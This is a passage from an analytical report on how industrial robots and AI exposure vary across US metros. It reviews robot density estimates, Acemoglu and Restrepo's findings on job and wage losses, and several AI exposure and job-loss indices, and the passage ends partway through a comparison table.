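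Fortune (2017) reported that Detroit's robots "leapt" from 5,753 in 2010 to 15,115 in 2015. These figures estimate how many robots Detroit would have if its plants matched the national average for their industries, so the increase reflects robot purchases nationally by the industries Detroit specializes in. Some of the increase could also come from better records. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, about 30% of the robots in the federation's data had no industry label, and that share fell over time. Unless Brookings corrected for this, robots that gained a label would look like new ones.

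### A ranking led by Los Angeles and Chicago

The Century Foundation, a think tank, used nearly the same method in a 2019 study of 262 metros. It found that the US had 0.75 robots per thousand workers in 2009 and 1.81 in 2017. The true increase may have been smaller, because the study estimated the number of robots by adding up yearly installations, which can miss older machines in the early years. Acemoglu and Restrepo put US density at about 1.4 in the late 2000s.

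The study's top ten metros for "robot intensity" are Los Angeles, Chicago, Houston, Phoenix, Detroit, Milwaukee, Philadelphia, San Jose, Indianapolis and Cleveland. Only Detroit is also among the five large metros with the highest robot density in the Brookings data, and the two-year gap between the studies cannot explain so large a difference.

The study's formula makes intensity a density by multiplying each industry's share of a metro's employment in 2000 by the industry's national number of robots per worker. But the ranking doesn't look like a ranking by density. Elkhart has three times Detroit's density in the Brookings data but ranks between 11th and 50th. The study also describes intensity as "basically zero" in most metros, although any metro with ordinary factories should have some. Both results would make sense if the figure grew with the size of the metro. This could have happened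 if the calculation used the metro's share of each industry's national workforce instead of the industry's share of the metro's workforce.

Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Detroit would also rank first by number of robots. The Century Foundation attributes Phoenix's high rank to primary metals, although that industry accounts for only 2% of the metro's manufacturing. It says primary metals receives the most robots each year, but in the federation's data the car industry does. The study may therefore have matched car robots to the wrong industry, in which case Detroit would lose its lead.

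The list is not good evidence that the largest cities have the most robots per worker. The study's regional averages are more plausible and agree with Brookings. In 2017, metropolitan areas in the five states around the Great Lakes averaged 3.6 robots per thousand workers, compared with 0.9 in the Mid-Atlantic.

### What factories report

*The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2023) uses about 35,000 plants' answers to the Census Bureau's 2018 survey, which asked how many robots each plant had in operation, how many it had bought and how much it had spent on them. The 9.8% of plants that had robots employed 22.5% of manufacturing workers.

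Leigh and colleagues ran their own survey in the fall of 2018. They invited 8,100 plants and got 428 usable responses (5.3%), 116 of them from plants with robots. They describe the resulting 27.1% as weighted, but it equals 116 divided by 428, so it doesn't appear to correct for the many large and car-related plants in the sample. The survey also left out plants with fewer than ten workers and counted automated vehicles as robots. It is more useful for comparing kinds of plants than for estimating a national rate.

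| | Census data | Leigh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plant size | 2-4% of plants with under 20 workers have robots, 26-29% of those with 250 or more | 19% of plants with 10-49 workers, 46% of those with 500 or more |
| Industry | Plants with robots employ 4% of workers in leather goods, 39% in transportation equipment | 18% of computer-related plants, 46% of car-related plants |
| Location | Under 1% of transportation equipment plants in the lowest quarter of states, 39% in the highest | 21% of plants on the Pacific coast, 36% around the Great Lakes |

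Plant size is the strongest predictor of whether a plant has robots in the census data. Within the same industry, a plant with at least 250 workers is 24 percentage points more likely to have robots than one with fewer than 20. Company size adds little once plant size is known, and age hardly matters. In the smaller survey, the effect of plant size is no longer statistically significant once Leigh and colleagues account for production volume and other advanced equipment. Large plants may therefore have more robots because they make long runs of the same product and have technical experience, rather than because of their size itself.

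Robot use also varies by industry. In the survey's basic model, a car plant with 40 workers and fairly high production has a 57% chance of using robots, compared with 31% for a similar plant in another industry. With 300 workers, the car plant's chance rises to 72%.

The effect of location is harder to isolate. In a model of the census data, industry and the size and age of the plant and its parent company account for 8.0% of the variation in which plants have robots. Adding the plant's metropolitan or micropolitan area raises this to 11.8%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as a sign that geography is important, but much of the increase could be due to chance. The US has about 900 of these areas. If most of them are in the sample of 29,500 plants, adding that many labels unrelated to robots would still raise the figure by nearly 3 points.

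The contrast between states also overstates the role of location. Sorting states by their rate of robot use guarantees a gap between the top and bottom groups, especially where a state has few plants. "Transportation equipment" includes aircraft and ships as well as cars, so part of the gap may reflect what the plants make. Still, the differences between states do not come only from small samples. Weighted by employment, 15% of state-industry combinations have a rate of robot use more than 5 percentage points below the industry's national rate, and 16% have a rate more than 5 points above it.

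### Robot hubs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked for areas that use more robots than expected given their industries. They took the share of plants with robots in each local industry, subtracted the industry's national share, and averaged the differences across the area. For example, if 15% of an area's food plants have robots and the national share is 10%, the difference for food is 5 percentage points. They call an area a robot hub if it is in the top quarter by this average and at least 20 of its plants answered the survey.

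Among 250 metropolitan areas, those with at least one robot integrator (a company that installs and programs robots for manufacturers) were about 20 percentage points more likely to be robot hubs. The likelihood was also 1.6 points higher for each extra percentage point of union membership and 2.0 points higher for each extra point in production workers' share of jobs. Education levels made no clear difference. These relationships may not be causal, since integrators may move to places that already have many robots. Together, the factors account for only 13% of the variation in which areas are hubs.

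Imputed figures can be misleading about unions and robot use. The Century Foundation found the lowest robot intensities in highly unionized states. But its method assigns the same number of robots per worker to union and nonunion plants in the same industry, so the result can only reflect differences in the states' mix of industries. The census data, which compare plants within industries, suggest that robot use is higher where unionization is higher.

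Imputed robot figures still help predict which plants use robots. Leigh and colleagues estimated the robots in each metro's factories from its industrial mix, and found that plants were 6.4 percentage points more likely to use robots for each standard deviation increase in the estimate. The difference was slightly larger, 7.9 points, for a standard deviation increase in the share of local manufacturing jobs that involve robot skills. Plants may find robots easier to adopt where they can learn from nearby plants and hire people who know how to run them.

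### Does density follow city size?

In the census data, a tenth of metropolitan and micropolitan areas have 77% of the robots, and half have almost none. But these are totals, and places with many factories would have more robots even if every factory had the same number.

Robot density has no clear relationship with metro size in the Brookings data, except that it varies more among small metros. The data cannot show whether size matters once industry is accounted for, because the figures are imputed from each metro's industrial mix. Two metros with the same mix get the same density whether they have 50,000 workers or 5 million.

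The direct evidence shows no sign of a size effect but is too thin to rule one out. Large metros usually have more jobs per unit of land. Leigh and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in this density lowers a plant's chance of using robots by about 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The closest measure of size in the hub analysis is whether an area was among the top 40 for manufacturing employment 30 years earlier. These areas were no more likely to be hubs than others with similar characteristics. However, they were more likely to have an integrator, so a large manufacturing center could still have an advantage that the comparison removes.

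Imputation may also introduce errors that depend on city size. It assigns robots to everyone in an industry, including engineers, designers and managers. San Jose's electronics companies probably employ many more of them per assembler than small-town electronics plants do, so San Jose's estimated density is likely too high. In the census data, plants with a larger share of production workers are more likely to have robots.

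Imputation also doesn't account for plant size. It assigns ten plants with 50 workers each the same number of robots as one plant with 500, although large plants are about three times as likely to have robots and have more of them per worker. If the largest plants tend to be in smaller metros, where land is cheaper, the estimates for those metros would be too low. Both errors would make large metros look denser in robots than they are. The census answers record robots and workers at each plant, so they could be used to measure the size of these errors.

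## What robots did to jobs and wages in US local labor markets

Acemoglu and Restrepo produced the most influential estimates of how robots affected US workers by comparing places whose industries adopted many robots with places whose industries adopted few. They found that robots lowered employment and wages between 1990 and 2007, and that the losses were about twice as large locally as nationally. Evidence for the years after 2009 is more mixed. Only indirect evidence exists on whether a robot eliminates more jobs in a small city than in a large one.

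### How robots remove jobs and create them

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, making a product takes many tasks. Workers can do all of them, robots can do some, and progress in robotics lets robots do more. When a plant gives a task to robots, it no longer needs the workers who did it, which is called the displacement effect. Robots also make the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it and have more money left for other things. This productivity effect raises demand for the work people still do, at the plant and elsewhere.

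Suppose robots take over the tasks of 20 workers in a plant that employs 100. If lower prices then raise sales by 10%, the 80 remaining jobs become 88, and the plant has lost 12 jobs. Sales would have to rise by 25% to restore all 100 jobs.

The outcome depends on how much money the robots save:

change in a zone's employment = (productivity effect × cost saving - displacement effect - income effect) × exposure to robots

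The income effect is small and comes from people working less when they receive more income from profits. Employment falls if robots are only slightly cheaper than workers, because displacement dominates, but it can rise if robots are much cheaper.

In the model, investment that does not take over workers' tasks always raises employment and wages because it has no displacement effect. Consistent with this, zones with more exposure to robots had worse employment and wage growth, while zones whose industries invested more in computers or in equipment overall had, if anything, better growth.

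Trade between places also spreads much of the gain from robots across the country, while most of the losses stay local. A car plant in Michigan sells to the whole country, so buyers everywhere benefit from lower prices, and its owners may live in another state. The workers it lays off live nearby, and when they spend less, local shops, restaurants and builders lose business.

### Comparing 722 commuting zones

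Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the model on the 722 commuting zones of the continental US, from 1990 to 2007. They stopped in 2007 to keep the Great Recession out of the results. Their measure of exposure to robots combines industry-wide changes with local industry shares, which makes this a shift-share design. They estimated how the change in employment varied with exposure:

change in employment-to-population ratio = β × exposure to robots + controls + error

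The ratio counts private-sector employees and leaves out the self-employed and government workers. The controls include region, age, education, race, population, imports from China, and the shares of jobs in manufacturing and in routine occupations. For wages, the study followed 250 demographic groups within each zone, because layoffs of low-paid workers would otherwise raise the average wage even if nobody got a raise.

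The exposure figures use data on European robots to filter out problems specific to US industries. The resulting employment coefficient is -0.45, and the wage effect is -0.88%. Each additional robot in the European measure corresponds to 1.15 additional robots in US industries, so the effect of one US robot is -0.45 / 1.15 = -0.39 for employment and -0.88% / 1.15 = -0.77% for wages. Economists call these instrumental variable estimates, with European robots as the instrument.

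A difference in exposure of one robot per thousand workers is moderate. It is the gap between Pittsburgh, at the 75th percentile of zones, and Omaha, at the 25th. The gap between Detroit and West Palm Beach, near the two extremes, is about nine robots per thousand.

### Local losses

| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Local, compared with other zones | National |
|---|---|---|
| Employment-to-population ratio | -0.39 percentage points | -0.2 percentage points |
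| Hourly wages | -0.77% | -0.42% |
| Jobs lost per robot | about 6 | 3.3 |

The margin of error on the local employment estimate runs from about -0.21 to -0.57 points, and on wages from about -0.5% to -1.1%.

If two zones each have 500,000 people and 300,000 workers, and one adds two more robots per thousand workers than the other, it gets 600 more robots. Its employment-to-population ratio falls by 2 × 0.39 = 0.78 percentage points relative to the other zone, which is 3,900 jobs, or 6.5 per additional robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo round this to six. Wages fall by about 1.5% relative to the other zone, or 31 cents an hour for someone who earns $20 an hour.

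Most of the six jobs lost per robot are outside manufacturing, which accounts for only 0.16 points of the 0.45-point drop associated with each robot in the European measure. The rest of the drop is in work such as construction, retail and personal services, where local spending fell. The estimates imply that about three-quarters of the people left without work stopped looking for it, and that more people claimed disability and retirement benefits.

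Employment fell more among men than among women (0.57 points against 0.34 in the European measure). Men lost jobs mainly in manufacturing, while women lost them mainly in other sectors. Wages fell most clearly in the bottom third of the distribution. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no gain for people with master's degrees or doctorates, although other computer technology has often helped highly educated workers.

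Over the same years, Chinese imports lowered the employment-to-population ratio by about 1 percentage point in the average commuting zone, two and a half times as much as robots did.

### Why the national losses are smaller

Comparing zones measures only the gap between them, so it misses any benefit they all share. The national estimate adds those benefits back. It rests, in effect, on the assumption that cheaper goods and higher profits offset 0.19 points of the 0.39-point loss when every zone adds one robot per thousand workers.

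In the two-zone example, one zone gains one robot per thousand workers and the other gains three, while the national average rises by one. If every zone got the same shared benefit of 0.19 points, the ratio would fall by 0.39 - 0.19 = 0.20 points in the first zone and by 3 × 0.39 - 0.19 = 0.98 points in the second. The gap between them would still be 0.78 points. In a zone with no new robots, the ratio would rise by 0.19 points.

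Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the size of the shared benefit from their model, not from the comparison of zones. They assume, for example, that robots cut the cost of the tasks they take over by 30% and that each robot does the work of three people. They say reasonable changes to these figures make little difference, but advise more caution about the national results than the local ones. In the 2017 version of the paper, they gave a range of 0.18 to 0.34 points for employment and 0.25% to 0.5% for wages. The published employment estimate is near the low end of the 2017 employment range.

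Nationally, the estimates imply that the 120,000 robots added between 1993 and 2007 led to a loss of about 400,000 jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo also projected effects to 2025 using two scenarios from the Boston Consulting Group. In the faster one, US industry would add 5.25 robots per thousand workers in a decade, and the employment-to-population ratio would be a full percentage point lower. Actual growth has been far slower. The count in the International Federation of Robotics' 2025 report is about 160,000 robots higher than its count for 2015, an increase of roughly one per thousand workers. If newer robots have the same effect as older ones, at 3.3 jobs lost per robot, that increase would mean a loss of about 530,000 jobs.

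### Earlier trends and Chinese imports

Zones that got many robots might have been losing jobs anyway. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked this by relating robot exposure after 1993 to changes in employment between 1970 and 1990, when there were few robots. They found no clear relationship (the coefficient is 0.006, with a margin of error of about ±0.14), and no clear earlier trend in wages either. Controlling for the earlier change in employment leaves the main estimate at -0.45.

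Chinese imports also hit factory towns, but they do not seem to explain the estimated effect of robots. Adding Chinese imports and routine jobs to the controls moves the coefficient only from -0.43 to -0.45. Imports grew fastest in industries such as electronics and clothing, while robots spread most in car making. *Local Shocks and Internal Migration* (Faber, Sarto and Tabellini, 2022) studied both shocks from 1990 to 2015 and found almost no correlation (0.06) between a zone's exposure to robots and its exposure to Chinese imports.

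Controlling separately for textiles, paper and printing matters more. These industries adopted few robots but lost many jobs to imports and digital media. Without this control, the places that depended on them make the less exposed zones look worse, and the estimated effect of robots on employment shrinks by about 30%. There is a good case for including the control, but the size of the estimate does depend on how the study treats the rest of manufacturing.

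### Criticisms of the shift-share design

The study covers 722 zones, but its robot figures cover only 19 industries. The share of jobs in car making alone explains 67% of the variation in exposure between zones. The economists Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Isaac Sorkin and Henry Swift developed a measure of how much each industry contributes to a shift-share estimate. By that measure, car making has a weight of 50% to 90% in the main results. The study therefore largely compares car towns with other places, and anything else that hurt car towns after 1990 could look like an effect of robots.

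Acemoglu and Restrepo separately estimate the effects of robots in car making and robots in all other industries. The employment coefficients are similar, at -0.46 for car making and -0.37 for other industries. Outside car making, the direction of the effect is clearer than its size, since the margin of error runs from about -0.14 to -0.60. The wage evidence is weaker. When they split the years into two shorter periods, the estimated wage effect of robots outside car making is -1.1%, with a margin of error that includes zero.

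Another criticism is that the margins of error may be too small. Two car towns in different states tend to prosper or struggle together, so they are not two independent pieces of evidence, but ordinary calculations treat them as if they were. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied a correction by Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel and found no systematic change in their margins of error. They think this is because their controls already capture the main shocks that similar zones share. Faber and colleagues instead ran placebo checks, which look for effects where there should be none. These suggested that chance was unlikely to explain their results on migration.

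The European data may also fail to separate the effect of robots from other causes of job losses. If foreign competition hurt car makers in both Europe and the US, they might all have bought robots and cut jobs in response. However, output grew in the US industries that adopted the most robots. Value added in car making, plastics and chemicals, and metal products rose by 2% to 4% a year between 1992 and 2007, so weak demand is a poor explanation for their job losses. It is harder to rule out another labor-saving change in the same industries, such as better-organized production lines.

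The Century Foundation suggests repeating the analysis with commuting zones drawn in other ways, citing work by Foote and colleagues on how sensitive the zones are to the method used to draw them.

### Robots during the recovery

The Century Foundation's study covers 2004 to 2017, with a focus on the recovery after 2009. It includes only people who were out of school and had no more than a high school diploma. It compares each metro with itself over time to estimate how these people's chance of having a job changed as robots increased.

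| Group | Effect of one more robot per thousand workers on the employment rate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 16-24, all metros | +1.2 points | Yes |
| Women aged 16-24, all metros | +0.3 points | No |
| Men aged 25-64, all metros | +0.1 points | No |
| Women aged 25-64, all metros | +1.0 points | Yes |
| Aged 16-24, Great Lakes states | -0.2 points | No |
| Aged 16-24, manufacturing in Great Lakes states | -3.5 points | Yes |
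| Aged 25-64, manufacturing in Great Lakes states | +0.1 points | No |

Nationally, robots were associated with slightly higher employment for some less educated workers and no clear change for others. The job losses were among young manufacturing workers in the five states around the Great Lakes, whose wages also fell by 4% to 5% for each additional robot per thousand workers. The Century Foundation suggests that robots elsewhere increased demand for goods and created other jobs, and that the strong economy hid some of the damage.

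The study claims that robots alone would have cut employment among young, less educated people in the Great Lakes states from about 34% in 2009 to 30% in 2017. Their employment actually rose to about 45.5%. The calculation appears to apply the 3.5-point loss for manufacturing workers to young people in every industry. Robot intensity in the region rose by about 1.6 robots per thousand workers, and 1.6 × 3.5 is 5.6 points, close to the predicted drop for young men. Using the study's estimate for young people in all industries, the drop would be only 0.3 points.

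These results should be treated as weaker evidence than the earlier ones for other reasons too. As the previous section explained, the study's metro figures may wrongly increase with city size. If so, part of the apparent benefit of robots could come from faster job growth in large metros. The study also leaves out Chinese imports, on the grounds that they made no difference to Acemoglu and Restrepo's results.

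The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because Acemoglu and Restrepo measured everyone over long periods and included rural areas, while the Century Foundation measured one group of workers in metros. The years do overlap, though, and when Acemoglu and Restrepo extended their analysis, they still found an employment loss of 0.34 points for each robot per thousand workers between 2000 and 2014, which includes the first half of the recovery. For 1990 to 2014, the employment loss is 0.25 points, smaller than in their main estimate, but the wage loss is larger, at 1.1%. They suggest that employers in exposed zones rehired some workers as wages there kept falling.

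### Fewer newcomers

If people move away from places that lose jobs, the employment-to-population ratio understates the job losses. A zone that loses 5% of its jobs and 5% of its people has the same ratio as before.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found some signs that robots reduced local populations, but no consistent effect. In one version of their analysis, one more robot per thousand workers reduced total employment by 2%, and a quarter of that drop came from a smaller population. Faber and colleagues found a clearer effect using fuller population counts and more flexible controls. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the growth of the working-age population by 0.78 percentage points per decade, compared with average growth of 9.3%.

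Robots reduced the number of people moving into exposed zones rather than increasing the number leaving. Faber and colleagues estimate that each robot reduced the number of working-age people moving in by almost four. The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. Their results for migration rates imply 0.7% fewer arrivals for each additional robot per thousand workers, while their results for the number of migrants imply about 2.4% fewer. House prices also grew more slowly in exposed zones, by 3.5% for each additional robot per thousand workers, which is consistent with fewer people wanting to live there.

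Robots and Chinese imports both cut factory jobs, but only robots had a clear effect on population. Faber and colleagues attribute this difference to business services, professional services and retail, where robots also reduced employment but Chinese imports did not. Many workers in those industries are educated, and educated people move more readily. For each 1% drop in employment caused by robots, the highly skilled population fell by 0.60% and the less skilled population by 0.27%.

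Robots reduced employment by similar amounts whether or not neighboring zones had many highly skilled people, but they slowed population growth only where neighboring zones did. A factory town near many educated potential migrants can therefore lose future residents as well as jobs. People who stay away from exposed zones probably live in the zones used for comparison instead, which makes it harder to treat the comparison zones as unaffected by robots.

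### Does a robot's effect depend on city size?

The controls in Acemoglu and Restrepo's analysis include the logarithm of population. This allows employment to grow at different rates in large and small zones, but it assumes that one more robot per thousand workers has the same effect in both. To test that assumption, a study could add a term that combines exposure and size:

change in employment-to-population ratio = β × exposure + γ × exposure × log(population) + controls + error

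If γ were positive, robots would do less damage in larger zones. None of the checks that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe includes the γ term or separates zones by size or density. Faber and colleagues divide zones by their neighbors' skills and by their share of service jobs, but do not report results by size.

The closest available evidence on whether robots did more harm in small zones comes from comparing two ways of weighting the zones. The main results weight each zone by population, so large cities have the most influence. Weighting every zone equally gives small zones more influence and produces larger losses, as we would expect if robots did more harm there. All the figures below use the European measure.

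| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Weighted by population | Weighted, without the ten most exposed zones | Every zone counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1990-2007 | -0.45 points | -0.57 points | -0.52 points |
| Employment, two shorter periods | -0.55 points | -0.70 points | -0.74 points |
| Wages, 1990-2007 | -0.88% | -0.78% | -0.93% |
| Wages, two shorter periods | -1.44% | -1.64% | -1.68% |

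The middle column leaves out ten zones. Most are small, but one is Detroit, which has a large population and the highest exposure of all. Without these zones, the weighted employment losses are about as large as the unweighted ones. Detroit seems to have lost fewer jobs per robot than other places, which may have more to do with its extreme exposure than with its size. Sequeira, Garrido and Santos (2020) also studied US commuting zones from 1990 to 2007 and concluded that the effect on employment becomes positive once robot use passes a certain level. The figures in the table are consistent with a smaller loss per robot where there are more robots, but they do not show that the loss becomes a gain.

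The gap is harder to dismiss in the most demanding version of the analysis, which gives each zone its own long-term trend. In that version, the employment loss is 0.51 points with population weights and 1.01 points without them. But small zones also differ from large ones in other ways, including their industries and their distance from other employers, so even this gap is only weak evidence that size matters.

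In the model, the productivity effect is stronger when robots save more money. This is one reason to expect smaller losses in large cities, where wages are usually higher. If a robot can do an hour of a worker's job for $14, it saves 30% where the wage is $20 and 44% where the wage is $25. The supply of robot integrators could matter too, because installation, programming and maintenance make up most of a robot's cost. Places with few integrators may pay more and save less. Acemoglu and Restrepo's national calculation assumes the same saving everywhere, so it includes neither difference.

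Applying the estimate to the small metros with the most robots would be risky even if the effect per robot were the same in every city. Kokomo, Indiana, had about 35 robots per thousand workers in the Brookings data. If each robot per thousand workers lowered the employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 points, Kokomo's ratio would be nearly 14 points lower than if it had no robots. But Acemoglu and Restrepo studied increases of no more than about 10 robots per thousand workers, even in the most exposed zones.

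## Scores of exposure to AI, in which large metros rank higher

Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019) found in *What jobs are affected by AI?* that large, dense metros were more exposed to AI than small towns and rural areas. In January 2019, ten months before that report, the same researchers had found small places more exposed to automation in general. Both reports came out before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, but large metros also rank higher on later scores made for generative AI. The average gap between urban and rural counties is only about 5 percentage points, however, and two metros of similar size can differ by more than twice that.

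### Matching patents to job descriptions

The November 2019 study uses a score developed by Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Most earlier forecasts relied on experts' judgments of what machines could do. Webb instead compared two sets of texts, on the theory that companies pay to patent the uses of AI they expect to sell.

Webb found 16,400 AI patents by searching for keywords such as "neural network". He then used software to extract about 8,000 verb-object pairs, such as "diagnose disease", and count how often they appeared in the patents' titles. He extracted pairs in the same way from O\*NET's descriptions of what workers do. For example, one of a doctor's tasks is to interpret tests to diagnose a patient's condition, which overlaps with patents for diagnosing diseases. An occupation's score depends on how much its tasks overlap with the patents, and important or frequent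 tasks count for more.

Muro and colleagues report the score in standard deviations from the average. Market research analysts score 3.03, computer programmers 1.96, registered nurses 0.44 and restaurant cooks -1.37. Of the 769 occupations, 740 have at least one task that overlaps with a patent.

A metro's score is the average score of its jobs. Among the 100 largest metros, San Jose has the highest score, at 0.20, and McAllen, Texas, has the lowest, at -0.24. Of the 100 most exposed metros in the full ranking, 47 are also among the 100 largest. We would expect about 26 if size made no difference.

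The very largest metros have only about average exposure on Webb's score, though. New York scores -0.05 and Los Angeles -0.03, and the ten most populous metros average almost exactly zero, the national average. The main contrast is between metros with ordinary exposure and small or rural places with less.

### Why factory and farm towns ranked high

The two most exposed metros in the full ranking are Elkhart, Indiana (0.43), and Dalton, Georgia (0.36), both small manufacturing centers that also ranked near the top for automation. Many AI patents are for factory tasks, such as controlling robots or detecting defects. Muro and colleagues cite clothing makers that train AI to spot faulty garments and car makers that use sensor data to predict when equipment will fail. As a result, production workers score 0.84, compared with 0.64 for business and financial workers.

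A metro's mix of ordinary jobs can affect its score as much as its technology industry does. Production workers score 0.84 and food preparation and service workers score -0.92, so moving a tenth of a metro's jobs from food service to production would raise its score by about 0.18, nearly as much as San Jose's lead over the national average.

Farming has the highest score of any job group, 1.48, which puts Bakersfield, Madera and Salinas, all in California, near the top. This result is doubtful because the report's example is an agricultural technician who uses mapping software to plan soil samples, while most farmworkers plant, pick and pack. A patent for identifying ripe fruit may overlap with a picker's job description without making the fruit easier to pick.

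Webb's map of AI exposure only partly reverses the automation map. Indiana ranks first among the states on both. The maps differ most clearly in places that depend on tourism. Brookings noted in 2020 that Nevada was among the states most exposed to automation but among the least exposed to AI, because few AI patents involve cooking or cleaning hotel rooms.

The patents also reflect what AI was used for in the 2010s. Their most common verbs include "recognize", "predict", "detect" and "classify", and writing is a small part of the list. Office and administrative workers score -0.34, and web developers score -0.07. A few years later, language models could draft letters and build websites, and newer scores put web developers near the top.

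### Rating tasks for language models

Most scores of exposure to generative AI use ratings that Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock published in 2023 in *GPTs are GPTs*. People and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, rated whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for each task without lowering the quality.

Each task falls into one of three groups. It may be exposed to a language model alone, exposed only with additional software built around the model, or not exposed. The most common version of the score, known as β, gives half weight to tasks that need additional software:

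β = share of tasks exposed to a language model alone + 0.5 × share exposed only with additional software

Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. A language model could speed up three of them on its own and another four with additional software. The occupation's β score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Physical jobs score close to zero. When *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applied β to job postings, short-order cooks averaged 0.043 and dishwashers 0.041.

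In a 2025 analysis, Brookings combined the 2023 ratings with local employment data. It estimates that 43% of workers in San Jose could see generative AI change at least half of their tasks, compared with 31% in Las Vegas. San Francisco, Durham, New York and Washington are also among the most exposed metros, while Toledo, Ohio, and Fort Wayne, Indiana, are among the least.

The 43% is probably the average exposure of all jobs rather than a share of workers, since the method Brookings describes produces an average. If generative AI could shift exactly 43% of every worker's tasks, the average would be 43%, but the share of workers with at least half of their tasks exposed would be zero. The figures are still useful for comparing places because Brookings calculated them all in the same way.

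Average exposure, the share of tasks that generative AI could affect, is 35% in the country's 821 highly urban counties and 30% in its 1,053 rural ones. San Jose and Las Vegas differ by 12 percentage points in exposure even though each has roughly two million people. The kind of work people do in a place is a much better guide to its exposure than whether the place is urban.

The earlier gap in exposure to automation was about as small, at roughly 6 points between rural areas and the ten most populous metros. Large metros rank higher for AI, whereas they ranked lower for automation, but in both cases most of the exposed work is of kinds that exist almost everywhere.

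High exposure may also do less harm in large metros if displaced workers there can find comparable work more easily. Measures of adaptive capacity are meant to estimate how easily workers can do this.

### Scores based on job postings

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, published scores for 386 metros in 2026. It started with ratings of how much human involvement almost 2,900 workplace skills still need, from substantial to little or none. For each sector, such as software development or retail, it calculated the share of skills that generative AI could transform fully or in a hybrid way, with some human involvement. It then averaged the sector scores for each metro, weighting them by each sector's share of the metro's Indeed postings over the 12 months to May 2026.

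Scores range from about 40 to 60, with an average of 44. San Jose is highest at 59, followed by Seattle (57), Washington (54), San Francisco (53) and Austin (52). Lexington Park, Maryland, and Los Angeles score about 50, and New York, San Diego and Huntsville, Alabama, about 49. The other 376 metros all score between roughly 40 and 49, so apart from a small group of technology centers, metros differ only modestly.

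Lexington Park and Huntsville are much smaller than the others in the top ten. Lexington Park has a naval air station that tests new military technology, and Huntsville has a long history of rocket and aerospace research. Employers in both advertise many technical and scientific jobs. The lowest scores are about 40 in Homosassa Springs, Florida, and Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, and about 41 in Gadsden, Alabama, Kankakee, Illinois, and Williamsport, Pennsylvania. Many of the job postings in these five metros are in manufacturing, health care and retail.

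Postings are more current than government employment surveys, but they cover vacancies rather than existing jobs. Employers need more postings to maintain the same number of workers in occupations with high turnover, such as retail sales. They may also fill some jobs through unions, agencies or personal contacts without advertising on Indeed. Because the scores are for whole sectors, an accountant at a hospital probably counts under accounting in one posting and under health care in another, depending on how Indeed classifies each posting.

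A slump in hiring can also change a metro's score even if its workforce stays the same. Suppose 30% of a metro's postings are in software, which scores 65, and the rest are in sectors that average 40. The metro scores 47.5. If software postings fall by half and the others stay the same, software's share drops to about 18% and the metro's score to 44.4. So if AI reduced hiring for exposed jobs, the most affected metros would start to look less exposed. Postings are already somewhat lower in highly exposed metros, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, which does not attribute this to AI.

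### From exposure to job loss

Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, published in March 2026, goes further and estimates how many jobs AI will eliminate in each metro. Digital Planet is a research center at Tufts University's Fletcher School. It also publishes an ordinary exposure score that combines the 2023 task ratings with two older measures, but its job-loss estimates come from a separate calculation:

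1. It collects records of what people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for, and estimates how much of that use automates each kind of work activity.
2. It divides this by how often workers do the activity across the economy, since a common activity will naturally appear more often in the records.
3. It assumes that AI has already automated 25% of the most affected tasks and scales all other tasks to match.
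4. It moves every task forward by the same amount along an S-shaped adoption curve. A task that is 1% automated today becomes 60% automated, and one that is 10% automated becomes 94% automated.
5. It calculates how much work remains in each occupation and whether that work requires more expertise. It then predicts employment from a relationship that David Autor and Neil Thompson estimated using data from recent decades.
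6. It reduces the predicted loss for physical occupations by a third, two-thirds or all of it.

Multiplying each occupation's predicted job loss by its local employment gives the metro's figure. In the middle scenario, AI eliminates 9.3 million of 151 million jobs, or about 6%. Computer programmers lose 55% of their jobs. The information sector loses 18% of its jobs, manufacturing 4%, and hotels and restaurants 0.6%.

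San Jose has the highest rate of job loss of any metro, 9.9%, according to The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*. Washington, Durham, San Francisco, Seattle, Austin and Boston are also near the top, along with smaller university towns such as Boulder, Ithaca and Ann Arbor. New York loses the most jobs in total, more than 600,000 out of about 9 million, but that is just under 7%, barely more than the national average.

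The national estimate of job losses ranges from 2.7 million to 19.5 million, depending on how quickly employers adopt AI. The highest estimate is seven times the lowest, while San Jose's predicted rate of job loss is only 1.6 times the national rate. For 33 occupations with 4.9 million workers, the predicted loss rises from under 10% to over 40% as adoption speeds up. The index is therefore better suited to ranking metros than to predicting how many jobs each will lose.

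Much of this uncertainty comes from steps 3 and 4. The curve magnifies small differences in the starting values, so a task that is 0.5% automated today ends up at 43%, and one that is 2% automated ends up at 75%. Records from two AI products are not precise enough to reliably tell such low values apart. The timing is uncertain too. Digital Planet says the losses will occur over the next two to five years, but it also states in its methodology that movement along the curve has no set conversion into years.

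The estimates also leave out any jobs that AI creates, because Digital Planet found too little evidence to include them. A metro with a predicted gross loss of 9.9% could therefore still gain jobs overall.

### How metros compare across the scores

The table shows the AI scores beside the automation forecasts of Frank and colleagues and of Muro and colleagues. "High" and "low" mark metros that a study lists among the most or least affected without giving a figure. Riverside's "low" is relative to other large metros.

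| Metro | Expected job impact, 2014 | Automatable tasks, 2016 | Webb's AI score, 2017 | Generative AI exposure, 2025 | Job-posting score, 2026 | Projected job loss, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose | 50.8% | 40.4% | 0.20 | 43% | 59 | 9.9% |
| Washington | 51.9% | 39.8% | 0.04 | High | 54 | High |
| Seattle | 57.2% | 43.6% | 0.10 | - | 57 | High |
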